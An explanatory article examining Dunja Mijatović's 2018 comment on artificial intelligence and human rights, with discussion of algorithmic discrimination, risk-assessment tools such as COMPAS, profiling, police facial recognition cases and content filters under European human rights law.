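# Dunja Mijatović's 2018 comments on artificial intelligence and human rights

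## The Commissioner's office and what she said about AI in 2018

On 3 July 2018, three months after taking office as the Council of Europe Commissioner for Human Rights, Dunja Mijatović published a short article titled *Safeguarding human rights in the era of artificial intelligence*. She named risks to privacy, equality, freedom of expression and freedom of assembly, and asked governments to answer for how public bodies and companies use the technology. The article was her first full statement on AI, and most of what she said on the subject during the rest of 2018 repeats it or refers to it.

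### The Council of Europe and its Convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation in Strasbourg that ten states founded in 1949. By 2018 it had 47 member states, including Russia and Turkey. It is separate from the European Union, though the two share a flag and people often confuse them.

The Council of Europe's main treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights (the Convention). A person who thinks a member state has violated one of the rights in it can bring a case to the European Court of Human Rights after exhausting the courts at home. A final judgment binds the state that loses, but in her *Annual Activity Report 2018* (2019), Mijatović counted selective compliance with judgments among the Court's problems.

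Only states can be defendants at the European Court of Human Rights, so nobody can sue Google there. But the Court has held that states must act to protect rights, including against private companies, as well as not violate those rights themselves. Through these duties to act, called positive obligations, the 1950 European Convention on Human Rights applies indirectly to commercial software.

A few Convention rights, such as the right not to be tortured, allow no exceptions. The rights to privacy, expression and assembly are qualified, which means a state may limit them if the limit passes a three-part test.

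The limit must have a basis in law that people can read and use to foresee roughly how it will affect them. A police force that began scanning faces in the street with only an internal memo to authorise it would fail this condition, however good its reasons. The limit must also serve a legitimate aim listed in the Convention, such as national security, the prevention of crime or the protection of other people's rights. The list is broad, and states rarely fail this condition. Most hard cases depend on the last condition, that the limit be "necessary in a democratic society". The Court takes this to mean that the measure must meet a pressing social need and go no further than that need justifies, so the judges look at how seriously it affects people's lives, what safeguards surround it and whether a milder measure would have worked.

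Mijatović used these ideas in a December 2018 article on anti-terrorism laws. By her own summary, she asked states to define offences precisely enough for journalists to foresee the consequences of their actions, and to restrict speech only where strictly necessary and proportionate to the aim. In her July article on AI, she wrote that the Court's case-law "sets clear boundaries" for private life, liberty and security, but she did not apply the test to any particular use of AI.

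### What the Commissioner can and cannot do

The Council of Europe (2018) describes the Commissioner as an "independent and impartial non-judicial institution". She does not take up individual complaints and cannot order a government to do anything. The organisation's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, elects her for a single six-year term.

The Commissioner relies on access and publicity. She visits countries, meets ministers, writes reports with recommendations and publishes letters to governments. She can also submit her views to the European Court of Human Rights in pending cases, though none of Mijatović's 2018 interventions concerned AI. Her office was small for one covering 47 states. Mijatović reported 24 permanent posts, three fixed-term posts and a budget of about €3.5 million, or 1.3% of the Council of Europe's ordinary budget.

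Mijatović addressed AI in a Human Rights Comment, a short public article that sets out her position on one theme. It is one of her least formal tools and has no legal force. When she writes a report on a country, she makes recommendations to named authorities and publishes their comments beside her own text. A Human Rights Comment is addressed to everyone, so no government has to reply. Still, she can use one to tell governments what she plans to ask them about later, and to gather scattered standards in one place where campaigners, ombudsmen and lawyers can find and quote them.

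Mijatović worked on media freedom before becoming Commissioner. She was Representative on Freedom of the Media at the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which has 57 participating states, from 2010 to 2017, according to *Dunja Mijatović*, her speaker profile for the digital rights conference RightsCon. Before that, she was a broadcasting regulator in Bosnia and Herzegovina, according to the French peace forum Normandie pour la Paix. Her career may explain why she devoted so much of the 2018 comment to online speech.

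### The record from April to December

On 16 April, two weeks into the job, she gave a keynote in Berlin at *Technology and the next frontier in human rights*. The Hertie School, a Berlin university, made an 82-minute recording of it. It is unclear whether she spoke about AI. In her *2nd Quarterly Activity Report 2018* (2018), she described her subject as "the most important human rights challenges in the digital environment", without mentioning AI. The talk is therefore a weak candidate for her first statement on AI.

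A more certain date for her comments on AI is 15 June, the last day of a visit to Estonia. In her closing statement, the Council of Europe's *Estonia*, she said she wanted human rights to guide policy in every area, "including when pursuing ambitious digitalisation and artificial intelligence projects". The statement, which was about pensions, care homes and violence against women, did not otherwise mention AI. During the same visit she discussed AI and human rights with the prime minister, Jüri Ratas, and she called that conversation "promising" in the 2018 comment less than three weeks later.

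The comment came out on 3 July, and the website openDemocracy carried a version the same day. In late September Mijatović sent a video message to a forum of the EU Fundamental Rights Agency, the EU's advisory body on rights. According to her *3rd Quarterly Activity Report 2018* (2018), the challenges she named were AI, migration and growing intolerance towards minorities, and hostile rhetoric and laws against campaigners. Her report on Estonia followed on 28 September and included a recommendation on robots and AI in the care of older people.

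Her longest remarks on AI after July were in *Warsaw Dialogue for Democracy* (2018), a keynote she gave at a Polish foreign ministry conference on 22 November. The theme was "Democracy 2.0". Before turning to technology, she told the audience not to lose sight of "Democracy 1.0", by which she meant the rule of law, human rights and democratic institutions. She called herself a "social media aficionado" with two Twitter accounts, and said she had made AI a thematic priority of her mandate.

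Much of the rest of the Warsaw speech condenses the comment, but she added a warning that AI could unfairly influence public opinion, tip elections or referendums, and confine people to "echo chambers" where they hear only their own side. In July she had written about bots and troll armies in terms of free expression and privacy, without mentioning votes. In Warsaw she also put more emphasis on whistle-blowers, campaigners and watchdog groups as a check on how governments use AI, but her five closing messages left out the comment's call for more transparency in algorithmic decisions.

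On 29 November, Mijatović told a Council of Europe committee on media and the information society that she planned to do more on AI. On 13 and 14 December, her office held a round-table in Helsinki with human rights defenders, the activists, lawyers and journalists who work to protect other people's rights. According to Mijatović, they discussed the risks of AI and other new technology for their work, and whether digital tools could help protect them. On 20 December, she addressed the OSCE's Permanent Council in Vienna and listed AI among her priorities, after migration, the rights of various groups, the safety of journalists and the protection of defenders.

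### The comment in two versions

In her 2018 comment, Mijatović argues that decisions based on calculation bring large benefits in many fields, but can also repeat prejudice while appearing objective. AI systems find patterns in data about people, and where the data reflect a society's prejudices, so do the results. Companies and authorities also gather the data, often without people's knowledge, and use them to profile people and predict their behaviour. She considers these problems worse because nobody answers for how the systems are designed, how they work or how they change over time. Her examples include job adverts, disability benefits, crime prediction, video filters and facial recognition. She sees a legal starting point in the Court's case-law and the Council of Europe's recently updated data protection treaty. She writes that states should build on this law, make companies respect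 human rights, teach the public about AI and equip ombudsmen and equality bodies to deal with new kinds of discrimination.

Mijatović writes near the top that people take decisions based on these systems with "no transparency, accountability or safeguards", which is in some tension with the many existing standards she lists later. The charitable reading is that the rules existed but hardly anyone was applying them to AI. It is odder that she omits the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, although she cites a draft EU directive on copyright and a study by an EU agency. The Regulation had applied since 25 May 2018, restricts decisions made by machines alone, and covered well over half of the 47 states in her remit.

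Mijatović does not define AI. She moves between "artificial intelligence", "algorithms", "big data analysis" and plain "software", and some of the systems she has in mind may have followed fixed rules rather than learning from data. The missing definition hardly matters for her purposes, since wrongly losing a benefit harms a person just as much when the program is simple. It matters more for anyone who wants to turn the comment into a law with a defined scope.

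The second version, openDemocracy's *In the era of artificial intelligence* (2018), has mostly the same wording but a different opening. Mijatović starts with the "ever-closer relationship" between humans and machines, which she says ought to become "a happy marriage", instead of satellite navigation and shop offers. Her line about how easily governments can now watch people permanently appears above the text, whereas in the original it comes more than halfway through.

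The largest cut in the openDemocracy text is the passage on criminal justice. In the Council of Europe version, Mijatović writes that AI in the justice system can be "a driver for improvement or an evil force". She reports that experts doubt the objectivity of models that predict crimes and reoffending, and mentions a team that was drafting ethical guidelines for the use of algorithms in courts. That team worked under the European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice, another Council of Europe body. Without this passage, the openDemocracy text covers facial recognition but not predictive policing or software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The omission weakens an article about the power of the state over individuals.

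The other cuts for openDemocracy are more institutional. They remove the discussion with Estonia's prime minister, Mijatović's remark that companies were ready to cooperate, and her promise to focus on AI during her mandate. One small edit changes the reasoning. In the original, heavy reliance on AI, which works by finding patterns, "can also" turn against users. In the openDemocracy version, such reliance involves finding patterns and "can therefore" turn against them, which makes the harm a result of finding patterns. Neither sentence is very clear, but the original is safer because finding patterns does not by itself harm anybody.

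In both versions, she ends by warning that without strict regulation, AI could turn into a "modern Frankenstein's monster". The monster stands for the harm people do with AI when its use is unregulated. Every harm she describes is something that people in governments or companies do to others with software, on purpose or through carelessness. She does not discuss loss of control over AI systems, though readers familiar with later debates about AI may take the image as a warning that machines will escape their makers. She does not discuss arms either, and the only "weapon" in the comment is facial recognition, as a means "to control people". She mentions jobs only in an example about who sees adverts for well-paid ones, and does not address whether AI will replace workers.

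### How much attention it got

AI was a minor part of Mijatović's work in 2018. In the foreword to her annual report, she named the four topics that recurred most: migration, women's rights, the rights of persons with disabilities, and the protection of human rights defenders and journalists. The last of the report's thirteen thematic sections covers AI and mostly summarizes her July comment. She wrote in the report that she had published seven Human Rights Comments in 2018, one of them on AI. She listed only six titles, so the seventh is probably the one her predecessor, Nils Muižnieks, published in January.

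The comment got little press coverage. In her third-quarter report, Mijatović listed six outlets that covered it: the news agencies ANSA and EFE, La Vanguardia, Última Hora, Världen idag and the French AI site ActuIA. More than fifty covered her statement on European migration policy, which came out two days later. Only openDemocracy ran the opinion-article version of the AI comment, whereas 21 outlets had run her spring article on the safety of journalists, according to her second-quarter report.

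The comment drew more interest on her own website, where it was among the three most viewed news items in 2018, along with a letter about Spain's public security law and the announcement that she had taken office. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which collects material on companies' conduct, posted extracts under a headline about her plan to focus her mandate on AI. In its highlights of 2018, the wider Council of Europe also named the impact of AI on human rights as an emerging challenge, alongside new forms of slavery and exploitation.

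Governments had an easy opportunity to respond on 20 December, when delegations at the OSCE replied to her address, but five of those replies did not mention AI. The EU's delegation thanked her for her work on campaigners, journalists and women's rights, and asked how monitors could get back into Crimea (*EU Statement in Response to the Address by the Commissioner*, 2018). For the United States, Macris praised her years as media representative and also discussed Ukraine (*Response to the Commissioner on Human Rights for the Council of Europe*, 2018). Norway's ambassador, Kongstad, highlighted gender equality and the safety of journalists (*Statement in response to the Commissioner for Human Rights*, 2018). Prokopchuk, for Ukraine, spoke almost entirely about Russia (*Statement in response to H.E. Dunja Mijatović*, 2018). The Russian ambassador, Lukashevich, came closest to the subject when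 he mentioned the protection of personal data in a list of fields where the Council of Europe has treaties (*На выступление Комиссара Совета Европы по правам человека Д.Миятович*, 2018).

This is weak evidence of hostility, or even of indifference. Diplomats use such replies to press their own disputes, and Russia had captured 24 Ukrainian servicemen less than four weeks earlier. The OSCE's agenda that day also included Georgia, Kosovo and a medal for Mijatović.

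## Equality: how algorithmic systems can discriminate

Mijatović makes her argument about equality in only a few sentences of her comment, which is on the Council of Europe's website. She writes that "machines function on the basis of what humans tell them" and that a system fed with human biases, conscious or not, will "inevitably" give biased results. She adds that software can then make matters worse by giving prejudice "an appearance of objectivity".

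### From biased records to biased decisions

Suppose a firm's managers have rejected good applicants from one district for years because they distrust the people who live there. If the firm trains software on those decisions, the software will give new applicants from the district low scores because their postcode is associated with past rejections. A rejected applicant could once accuse a manager of prejudice, but the firm now calculates everyone's score in the same way, so she would have to know about the old decisions to see what is wrong with hers.

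If most people in the district belong to an ethnic minority, this is probably indirect discrimination: a rule that looks neutral but puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. It would be direct discrimination if the software used ethnicity itself. *Recruiter of computer?*, published by the Dutch equality body, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, explains the distinction to employers in much the same way and warns that they are responsible even when an algorithm discriminates by accident.

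Mijatović doesn't distinguish between direct and indirect discrimination, although they need different remedies. A firm can stop its software from using ethnicity directly by deleting that column from the data. But the software can still use postcode as a proxy for ethnicity, and this can be harder to detect without the deleted data, because nobody can compare how the software treats each group. Indirect discrimination can also sometimes be justified. A fire service may be able to justify a strength test that more women than men fail, but it could hardly justify a rule against hiring women.

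She also writes that because biased input gives biased output, the lack of diversity in the design of AI is "therefore a key concern". The "therefore" is too strong, because a diverse team that trains a model on the firm's old decisions will get the same low scores for the same district unless somebody on the team thinks to check. Diversity may make that check more likely, and designers can also introduce bias when they choose what a system predicts, which data it uses and what counts as success. But biased records are a separate source of bias, and a government does not correct them by funding diverse hiring.

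### The evidence she offered

Mijatović writes that women, ethnic minorities, people with disabilities and LGBTI people particularly suffer from biased algorithms. One of her examples is about women and job adverts, and another is about people who wrongly lost healthcare or disability benefits, but none is specifically about LGBTI people.

Her most concrete example is job adverts. She says "studies" have shown that Google displays adverts for highly paid jobs more often to men than to women. She doesn't name them, but her description fits an experiment by Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014) in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*. In May 2014, they ran 1,000 automated browsers and randomly set half to "female" and half to "male" on Google's page for editing advertising profiles. Every browser visited 100 popular employment sites, then opened the Times of India and recorded the adverts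 there.

Two adverts from one career coaching service, for executive jobs paying over $200,000, appeared 1,852 times to the "male" browsers (about 8.6% of all the adverts they were shown) and 318 times to the "female" ones (about 1.5%). To check that the two groups really differed, the researchers trained a statistical model on the adverts from 900 browsers and used it to predict the gender setting of the remaining 100. It was correct 93% of the time, a result very unlikely to occur by chance.

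This was one of five experiments on gender, and the other four found no significant difference. One of those four repeated the same design in July, but the coaching adverts had almost disappeared by then and appeared only 48 times, always to "men". The finding is therefore solid for one advertiser in one month, but it is little evidence about Google's adverts in general. The browsers were also not real job seekers, and the adverts were for coaching rather than particular vacancies.

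The larger problem for Mijatović's argument is that Datta and colleagues could not tell who or what caused the difference, because they saw only what went into Google's system and what came out. The coaching firm may have asked to target men, which Google's policies allowed. The system may have learned that men clicked more often, or other advertisers may have outbid the firm to reach women. Only the second explanation fits her account of a machine that learns from biased human behaviour. The researchers still called the result discrimination, because encouraging mostly men to seek well-paid jobs could widen the pay gap whatever the cause. That is a reasonable view of the outcome, but Mijatović used the finding to support a claim about how such outcomes arise.

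She also cited *#BigData*, a paper that the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA) had published on 30 May 2018. It explains how discrimination can occur when organisations use algorithms to make decisions, and suggests solutions. According to Equinet's page on it, the paper covers how computers "learn to discriminate", how to audit and repair algorithms, and the problems caused by a lack of data on protected characteristics. For instance, to check whether a lending model treats Roma applicants worse, an auditor has to know which applicants are Roma, but the bank may have good reasons not to ask.

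FRA's *Big data, algorithms and discrimination*, a short summary published in September 2018, recommended four steps: check the quality of the data, be open about the data, code and logic, assess the effect on fundamental rights, and have experts from several fields review the system. It also accepted that algorithms can make decisions more consistent. The summary explained the risk of discrimination but did not measure it. According to FRA's *Test algorithms for bias to avoid discrimination*, the agency's first "hands-on evidence" of how bias develops came only in 2022, in a report on predictive policing and the detection of offensive speech.

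Her last source on equality was the Toronto Declaration, a set of demands. The human rights organisations Amnesty International and Access Now led its drafting and launched it on 16 May 2018 (Access Now, 2018). Sherif Elsayed-Ali of Amnesty wrote in openDemocracy's *Human rights and artificial intelligence* that people debating the ethics of AI rarely gave human rights more than a passing mention. Some had begun to argue that AI ethics should vary by culture, which he thought would give people in different places different levels of protection.

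Mijatović describes the declaration as a call for "safeguards", but the text, the Toronto Declaration's *Protecting the right to equality and non-discrimination in machine learning systems*, is a good deal more demanding than that. It asks states to:

- stop using tools that discriminate, or requiring companies to use them
- look for discrimination before they buy or use a system, and keep looking while they use it
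- tell the public where they use machine learning, and avoid systems nobody can scrutinise, above all in high-risk settings
- pass binding laws against discrimination by companies, and guarantee a remedy to anyone harmed

Under the Toronto Declaration, companies should assess the risk of both direct and indirect discrimination, correct for it, and send high-risk systems to independent auditors. If they cannot reduce the risk enough, they should not deploy the system. The declaration also treats biased datasets and the narrow background of designers as separate sources of discrimination, whereas Mijatović links them. It has no legal force of its own, though many of its demands restate duties that states already have under human rights treaties.

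### Whether bias is inevitable

Her word "inevitably" invites two questions: whether bias can arise without prejudiced input, and whether prejudiced input always leads to bias.

The best evidence on the first comes from another advert. For *Algorithmic Bias?* (2019), Lambrecht and Tucker worked with a small website about careers in science and technology to run the same Facebook advert in 191 countries. They asked Facebook to show it to both men and women, but over 20% more men than women saw it. The gap was widest among people in their prime working years.

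They then tested three explanations that Mijatović's account would suggest, and the data supported none of them. Women who saw the advert clicked on it more often than men did, on 0.167% of showings against 0.131%, which counts against the idea that the system had learned to expect fewer clicks from women. Women also spent more time on Facebook than men, so a lack of time there did not explain the gap. Nor did the system seem to have absorbed the sexism of each country, since the gap was no larger where fewer women worked or went to school, or where the World Bank rated equality lower.

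The remaining explanation was price. When someone opens a page, advertisers bid for the space in an automatic auction. The careers website offered the same maximum price for a man's click as for a woman's. But shops value women as customers, particularly younger women, and Facebook advised advertisers to bid about five cents more to reach women. A website that bids the same for everyone will therefore lose more of the auctions for women, and its advert will go mostly to men, even if nobody involved thinks that women are unsuited to science.

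Lambrecht and Tucker call the price explanation "suggestive rather than conclusive", because they could not see the auctions. Men also saw the advert more often than women on Google, Instagram and Twitter, although on Instagram men did click more. Shops may pay more to reach women because women still do most of the household shopping, in which case inequality would affect the price. But if "human biases" covers every social pattern that affects a price, the claim becomes hard to disagree with and not very useful. Lambrecht and Tucker posted a version of the study in October 2016, so the evidence was available when Mijatović wrote.

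A regulator who read the advertising algorithm's code would find instructions to keep costs down but nothing about gender. The obvious remedy for this indirect discrimination is to run separate campaigns for men and women, with separate budgets. When the researchers tried this, Facebook rejected the advert because its rules against direct discrimination did not let employers target one sex.

Bias can also arise when developers train a system on more data from one group than from another. The UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, notes in *Big data, machine learning, consumer protection and privacy* that the results may then be skewed towards the first group. It adds that someone could deliberately distort the training data and use the software to hide it.

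Biased input does not have to produce a biased decision, because people can intervene. *Algorithmic discrimination in Europe* (Gerards and Xenidis, 2020) recounts that Amazon developed a hiring model in 2014 and abandoned it after finding that it discriminated against women. In 2023, the Dutch equality body told the dating app Breeze that it was not only allowed but required to adjust its algorithm to prevent discrimination. How an algorithm is judged also depends on what it is compared with. Lambrecht and Tucker cite research in which algorithms helped judges make better bail decisions, and other work suggesting that hiring algorithms can be less biased than the people they assist.

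A better version of Mijatović's claim is that biased data will usually produce biased results unless someone looks for the bias and corrects it. She probably meant something like this, because the safeguards she asks for would have little point if bias were inevitable.

On 18 February 2025, the Dutch equality body found in its Opinion 2025-17 that Facebook's algorithms enable gender discrimination in job adverts. Basile's *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* examines the opinion. Dotto (2025) reported it for CNN under the headline *European human rights body rules Facebook algorithms enable gender discrimination*, which could mislead, since this is a national body with no connection to the Strasbourg court. The decision goes further than the 2014 experiment could, because it connects unequal delivery to a particular company's system. Indirect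 discrimination doesn't require intent, so a company cannot escape a finding of it merely by showing that nobody meant to exclude women.

### Predicting who will reoffend

Mijatović does not explain why experts doubt the objectivity of models that predict reoffending. The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a program that some American courts use when sentencing. It rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, based on 137 questions about topics such as criminal history, family and trouble paying bills. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS overestimated the risk for black defendants and underestimated it for white ones. Northpointe, which made the program, defended its accuracy for both groups.

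Both sides can be right about the numbers. Take two groups of 100 people, and a tool that flags those it rates as likely to reoffend:

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| People the tool flags | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged people who do reoffend | 40 | 16 |
| Share of flags that are right | 80% | 80% |
| Share of reoffenders the tool catches | 80% | 80% |
| People who do not reoffend | 50 | 80 |
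| Of these, people the tool wrongly flags | 10 (20%) | 4 (5%) |

The maker of this tool can correctly say that flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, and that the tool catches the same share of reoffenders in each. A person in the first group who would never have reoffended is also right to say that the tool was four times as likely to flag her as someone in the second group who would never have reoffended.

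The difference follows from arithmetic. With both shares fixed at 80%, the tool makes one wrong flag for every four right ones, so the number of wrong flags is a fifth of the number of reoffenders. The proportion of non-reoffenders it flags is therefore 0.2 × (reoffenders ÷ non-reoffenders). That gives 0.2 × 50/50, or 20%, in the first group and 0.2 × 20/80, or 5%, in the second. The gap closes only if the groups reoffend at the same rate, if the tool never wrongly flags anyone, or if its makers give up one of the equal 80% figures. They could flag more people in the second group until 16 of its 80 non-reoffenders, or 20%, were wrongly flagged. Even if they also flagged all 20 reoffenders, only 20 of the 36 flags, or 56%, would be right. They could also apply a different threshold to each group, but treating people differently because of their group looks like direct discrimination.

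The figures of 50 and 20 may not reflect how people actually behave, because developers learn who reoffended from police and court records, which depend partly on where the police look. If officers patrol the first group's neighbourhoods more heavily, they will catch more of its offenders, and the tool will score its members as riskier. Testing the tool against the same records will not reveal the problem. Mijatović's argument about biased data is strongest here, but it differs from ProPublica's complaint, and correcting the records would not remove the conflict if the groups really did reoffend at different rates.

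Five months after her comment, on 3 and 4 December 2018, the Council of Europe's justice-efficiency commission (CEPEJ) adopted the guidelines she had mentioned. CEPEJ's *European Ethical Charter on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Judicial Systems* (2018) sets out the five principles of respect for fundamental rights, non-discrimination, quality and security, transparency and fairness, and control by the user. According to a presentation note by CEPEJ (2018), the commission gave discrimination its own principle because data processing, particularly in criminal matters, can reveal existing discrimination by grouping people. Designers must not reproduce or aggravate that discrimination, and should correct it where they find it. The charter also encourages using machine learning to fight discrimination, which suggests that CEPEJ does not see biased results as inevitable.

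The charter supports using AI in civil and commercial cases but calls for "the greatest reservations" in criminal ones. A study attached to it found that European judges very rarely used predictive tools in criminal trials. The only example it identified was HART, which Durham police in England were testing. HART uses about thirty factors, including postcode and gender. The study reports that it was 98% effective at predicting low risk and 88% at predicting high risk. Such figures cannot establish whether a tool is fair because they do not show how its errors are distributed across groups.

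The study's discussion of COMPAS is less careful. The criticism in the main text is that the program rated black defendants as high risk twice as often, and only a footnote makes clear that the dispute is about wrong ratings. In the table above, the tool flags the first group two and a half times as often, mostly because the groups reoffend at different rates.

The study is better on what a defendant needs, saying that anyone whose judge might use such a tool should be able to challenge its scientific validity, the weight it gives each factor and any wrong conclusion. It also gives a practical reason to worry about an appearance of objectivity. A judge may prefer to follow a prediction because departing from it means taking on more responsibility if the defendant reoffends. In October 2024, representatives of the Council of Europe's member states extended its guidance to prison and probation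 services in *Recommendation CM/Rec(2024)5*.

CEPEJ did not say which kind of equality a risk tool should satisfy. A designer could meet every procedural requirement in the charter, publish the table above, and still not know whether the tool was discriminatory. Somebody has to decide how many people may be wrongly flagged to catch one more reoffender, and whether that number may differ between groups. The study expresses doubt that a private company should make that choice without institutional control.

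## Privacy, expression and assembly: profiling, facial recognition and content filters

Software can violate people's rights even if it treats every group alike. A camera system that recognised all faces equally well would still scan everyone who walked past. In her comment for the Council of Europe, Mijatović worried about such cameras, about filters that remove lawful speech and about the profiles that companies and authorities build from personal data. She accepted some of the aims behind them, calling facial recognition a potentially "powerful tool" for finding terrorist suspects and welcoming efforts to stop the spread of violent extremist videos. Under the Convention's test for limiting rights, the dispute is therefore about whether a clear law authorises each practice, whether the practice is necessary and what safeguards surround it.

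### Profiling

Suppose a woman lets a fitness app record her location all day to count her steps. The log also shows a weekly visit to a cancer clinic, evenings at a political party's office and, since March, nights at a new address. She agreed to share her movements, but anyone with the log and a map can infer things about her health, politics and family life. If the company sells the log to a data broker, a firm that combines records from many sources, the broker can add her purchases, compare her with millions of other people and predict things that no single record reveals. An insurer or employer may then act on a prediction she has never seen, so she can't correct it if it is wrong.

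Mijatović's description only partly covers this case. She mentioned predictions of behaviour, but wrote that people "provide" data on their health, political ideas and family life, and the woman with the app provided none. In the Council of Europe's *Algorithms and Human Rights* (2018), a study that Mijatović cited elsewhere in her comment, a committee of experts explained the problem more clearly. They wrote that two innocuous pieces of data can "breed" when software compares them with a much larger set, and produce "baby data" that the person could not have predicted. David Kaye, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, raised the same problem in a report on AI submitted in August 2018. According to EDRi's *UN Special Rapporteur analyses AI's impact on human rights* (2018), he objected that profiling leads to inferring "sensitive information about people that they have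 not provided or confirmed".

Companies often use consent to justify profiling, but people cannot meaningfully agree to conclusions that have not been drawn yet. Opting out may not help much either. The Council of Europe committee cited 2012 Berkeley research on cookies, the small files websites use to recognise a browser. As more people deleted them, companies made more use of tracking methods users cannot see.

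Article 8 of the Convention protects private life. The European Court of Human Rights restated in *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) that a state interferes with this right by storing data about someone's private life, even if it never uses them. The interference may still be lawful. The Council of Europe committee accepted that profiling can help to detect fraud, and a benefits office can probably justify comparing claimants' declared income with their tax records. Searching everyone's location data for claimants who seem to have a partner at home would be much harder to justify, because the office would learn a great deal about people who had done nothing wrong.

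### Facial recognition

For live facial recognition, police start with a watchlist of photographs. Software measures the features of each face and converts them into a template, essentially a list of numbers. Street cameras capture the faces of passers-by, and the software compares a template of each face with those from the watchlist. If two are similar enough, an officer gets an alert, looks at both images and decides whether to approach the person. The police set the similarity threshold. If they lower it, they will find more of the people they want but also stop more people who are not on the watchlist.

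Facial recognition can have a very low error rate. McMillan (2026), in *ALL YOUR FACES ARE BELONG TO US*, a local newsletter article about Cambridge, reports on two six-hour police operations in Peterborough. Police scanned 56,534 faces against watchlists of fewer than 600 people and got ten alerts, nine of which they confirmed as matches. These figures don't show how many wanted people the system missed. The privacy objection also remains, since the police had to process more than 56,000 faces to find nine people. The system automatically deletes the data of anyone who triggers no alert, which is a real safeguard. But the EU's data protection regulators, in guidelines that the European Court of Human Rights quoted, consider the processing a serious interference even if police delete the biometric template at once.

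Mijatović also linked facial recognition to assembly and press freedom. To name people in a photograph of ten thousand demonstrators, a police officer once had to recognise their faces, but software can now search for all of them. Someone who fears that the police or her employer will find out she attended has a reason to stay at home, even if nobody ever looks her up. An official likewise has a reason not to meet a journalist at a railway station. A measure that interferes with private life can therefore also restrict expression (Article 10) and assembly (Article 11). This deterrent, which lawyers call a chilling effect, is hard to measure because it consists of things people don't do, and Mijatović offered no evidence of its size.

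The Court ruled on such a case five years and a day after her comment. On 23 August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist who faced prison over peaceful protests. Police found pictures on a public Telegram channel and identified Glukhin in less than two days, although nothing in the pictures named him. A week after the protest, they arrested him at a metro station and, by his account, told him that the facial recognition cameras had identified him. A Moscow court fined him 20,000 roubles, about €283, for failing to notify the authorities in advance that he would protest with a "quickly (de)assembled object".

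The European Court of Human Rights first had to decide whether the police had used facial recognition at all, because Russian law did not require them to record it. The judges accepted that they had, since nothing else explained the speed of the identification and the government did not deny it. They then applied the test for limiting rights:

- **Legal basis:** Russian law did authorise the measures, but the judges had "strong doubts" about its quality, because it seemed to allow the processing of biometric data in connection with any judicial proceedings.
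- **Legitimate aim:** They assumed that the aim was to prevent crime.
- **Necessity:** The measures failed here. Live facial recognition needs the highest level of justification, and Glukhin had committed a minor offence that endangered nobody.

They unanimously found violations of Articles 8 and 10, and accepted that using the technology against peaceful protesters "could have a chilling effect".

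The judgment strongly supports Mijatović's warning. Moscow installed facial recognition cameras in its metro in the spring of 2018, shortly before she wrote, and by 2022 the city had more than 220,000 such cameras. But Russia had left the Convention in September 2022 and no longer answered the Court's letters, so the judgment probably changed little there.

The judges also declined to say whether police may use facial recognition in general. Cocito (2024), in *Glukhin v. Russia*, reads the judgment as ruling out the blanket use of the technology to identify protesters unless detailed rules and adequate safeguards are in place. The judgment may go further than that, because Glukhin won on necessity, and better rules alone would not have justified tracking him down over a cardboard figure. It offers much less guidance on using facial recognition to find a rape suspect.

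London's Metropolitan Police tested fixed live facial recognition cameras in Croydon from October 2025 to March 2026. More than 470,000 people passed them and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026), or about one arrest for every 2,700 people. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) reports that those arrested included suspects wanted for rape and kidnap, and that crime in the area fell by 10.5% on the previous year. The arrests are better evidence that the cameras work than the fall in crime, because crime can fall in one district for many reasons and the Home Office gave no comparison with similar districts.

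The Home Office also reports that police used facial recognition at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival to stop 86 registered sex offenders, and arrested seven of them for breaching their conditions. The software presumably recognised the other 79 correctly too, so an accurate match doesn't show that someone should be on a watchlist.

The campaign group Big Brother Watch wants the Metropolitan Police to stop using facial recognition until Parliament has passed a law. According to SC Media, the group is worried about racial bias and cites a man whom police wrongly arrested after a match. The government now agrees that a specific law is needed, though it hasn't paused the use of the technology. On 4 November 2026, the Home Office described the existing rules as a "vast patchwork system". It promised a law that would limit the technology to places where officers believe wanted people could be, and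 a watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a police force.

William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). But he asked how the law would define necessity and proportionality, and noted that police forces were using facial recognition in different ways.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, except for three purposes. Police may use it to look for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent a terrorist attack or another imminent threat to life, or to find suspects in serious crimes listed in the Act. A country must pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions, and a court or independent authority must normally approve each use.

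Italy is testing the limits of these exceptions. In July 2026, while Italian politicians were debating a draft decree, a European Commission spokesperson said there was a "clear ban" on using AI to monitor people's daily movements in public. Italian government sources replied that Italy would continue to respect the AI Act, according to Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, Ue* (2026). By 1 October, Italy had switched on real-time facial recognition, McConvey reported in *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition as EU calculates risk* (2026). Whether this breaches the ban depends on whom the Italian police look for and who authorises the search.

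### Content filters

Platforms use two main kinds of filter. One compares uploads with stored digital fingerprints of known songs and videos. It can detect a copied song but cannot determine whether the upload is a pirated copy or a parody. The other learns from examples and estimates whether a new video belongs to a category such as extremist propaganda, so it can misclassify a news report about a bombing as propaganda.

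Mijatović took her example from the Council of Europe study, which reported that Facebook and YouTube had adopted automatic filters for extremist videos without revealing how they decided what was "extremist" or "clearly illegal". This was slightly out of date by July 2018, because Facebook had published its moderators' internal guidelines in April. But guidelines for human moderators don't show what a filter has learned, so her point still holds. A user whose video is removed can't tell whether she broke a rule or the filter made a mistake, and outsiders can't check whether the filter removes more from one political side than the other.

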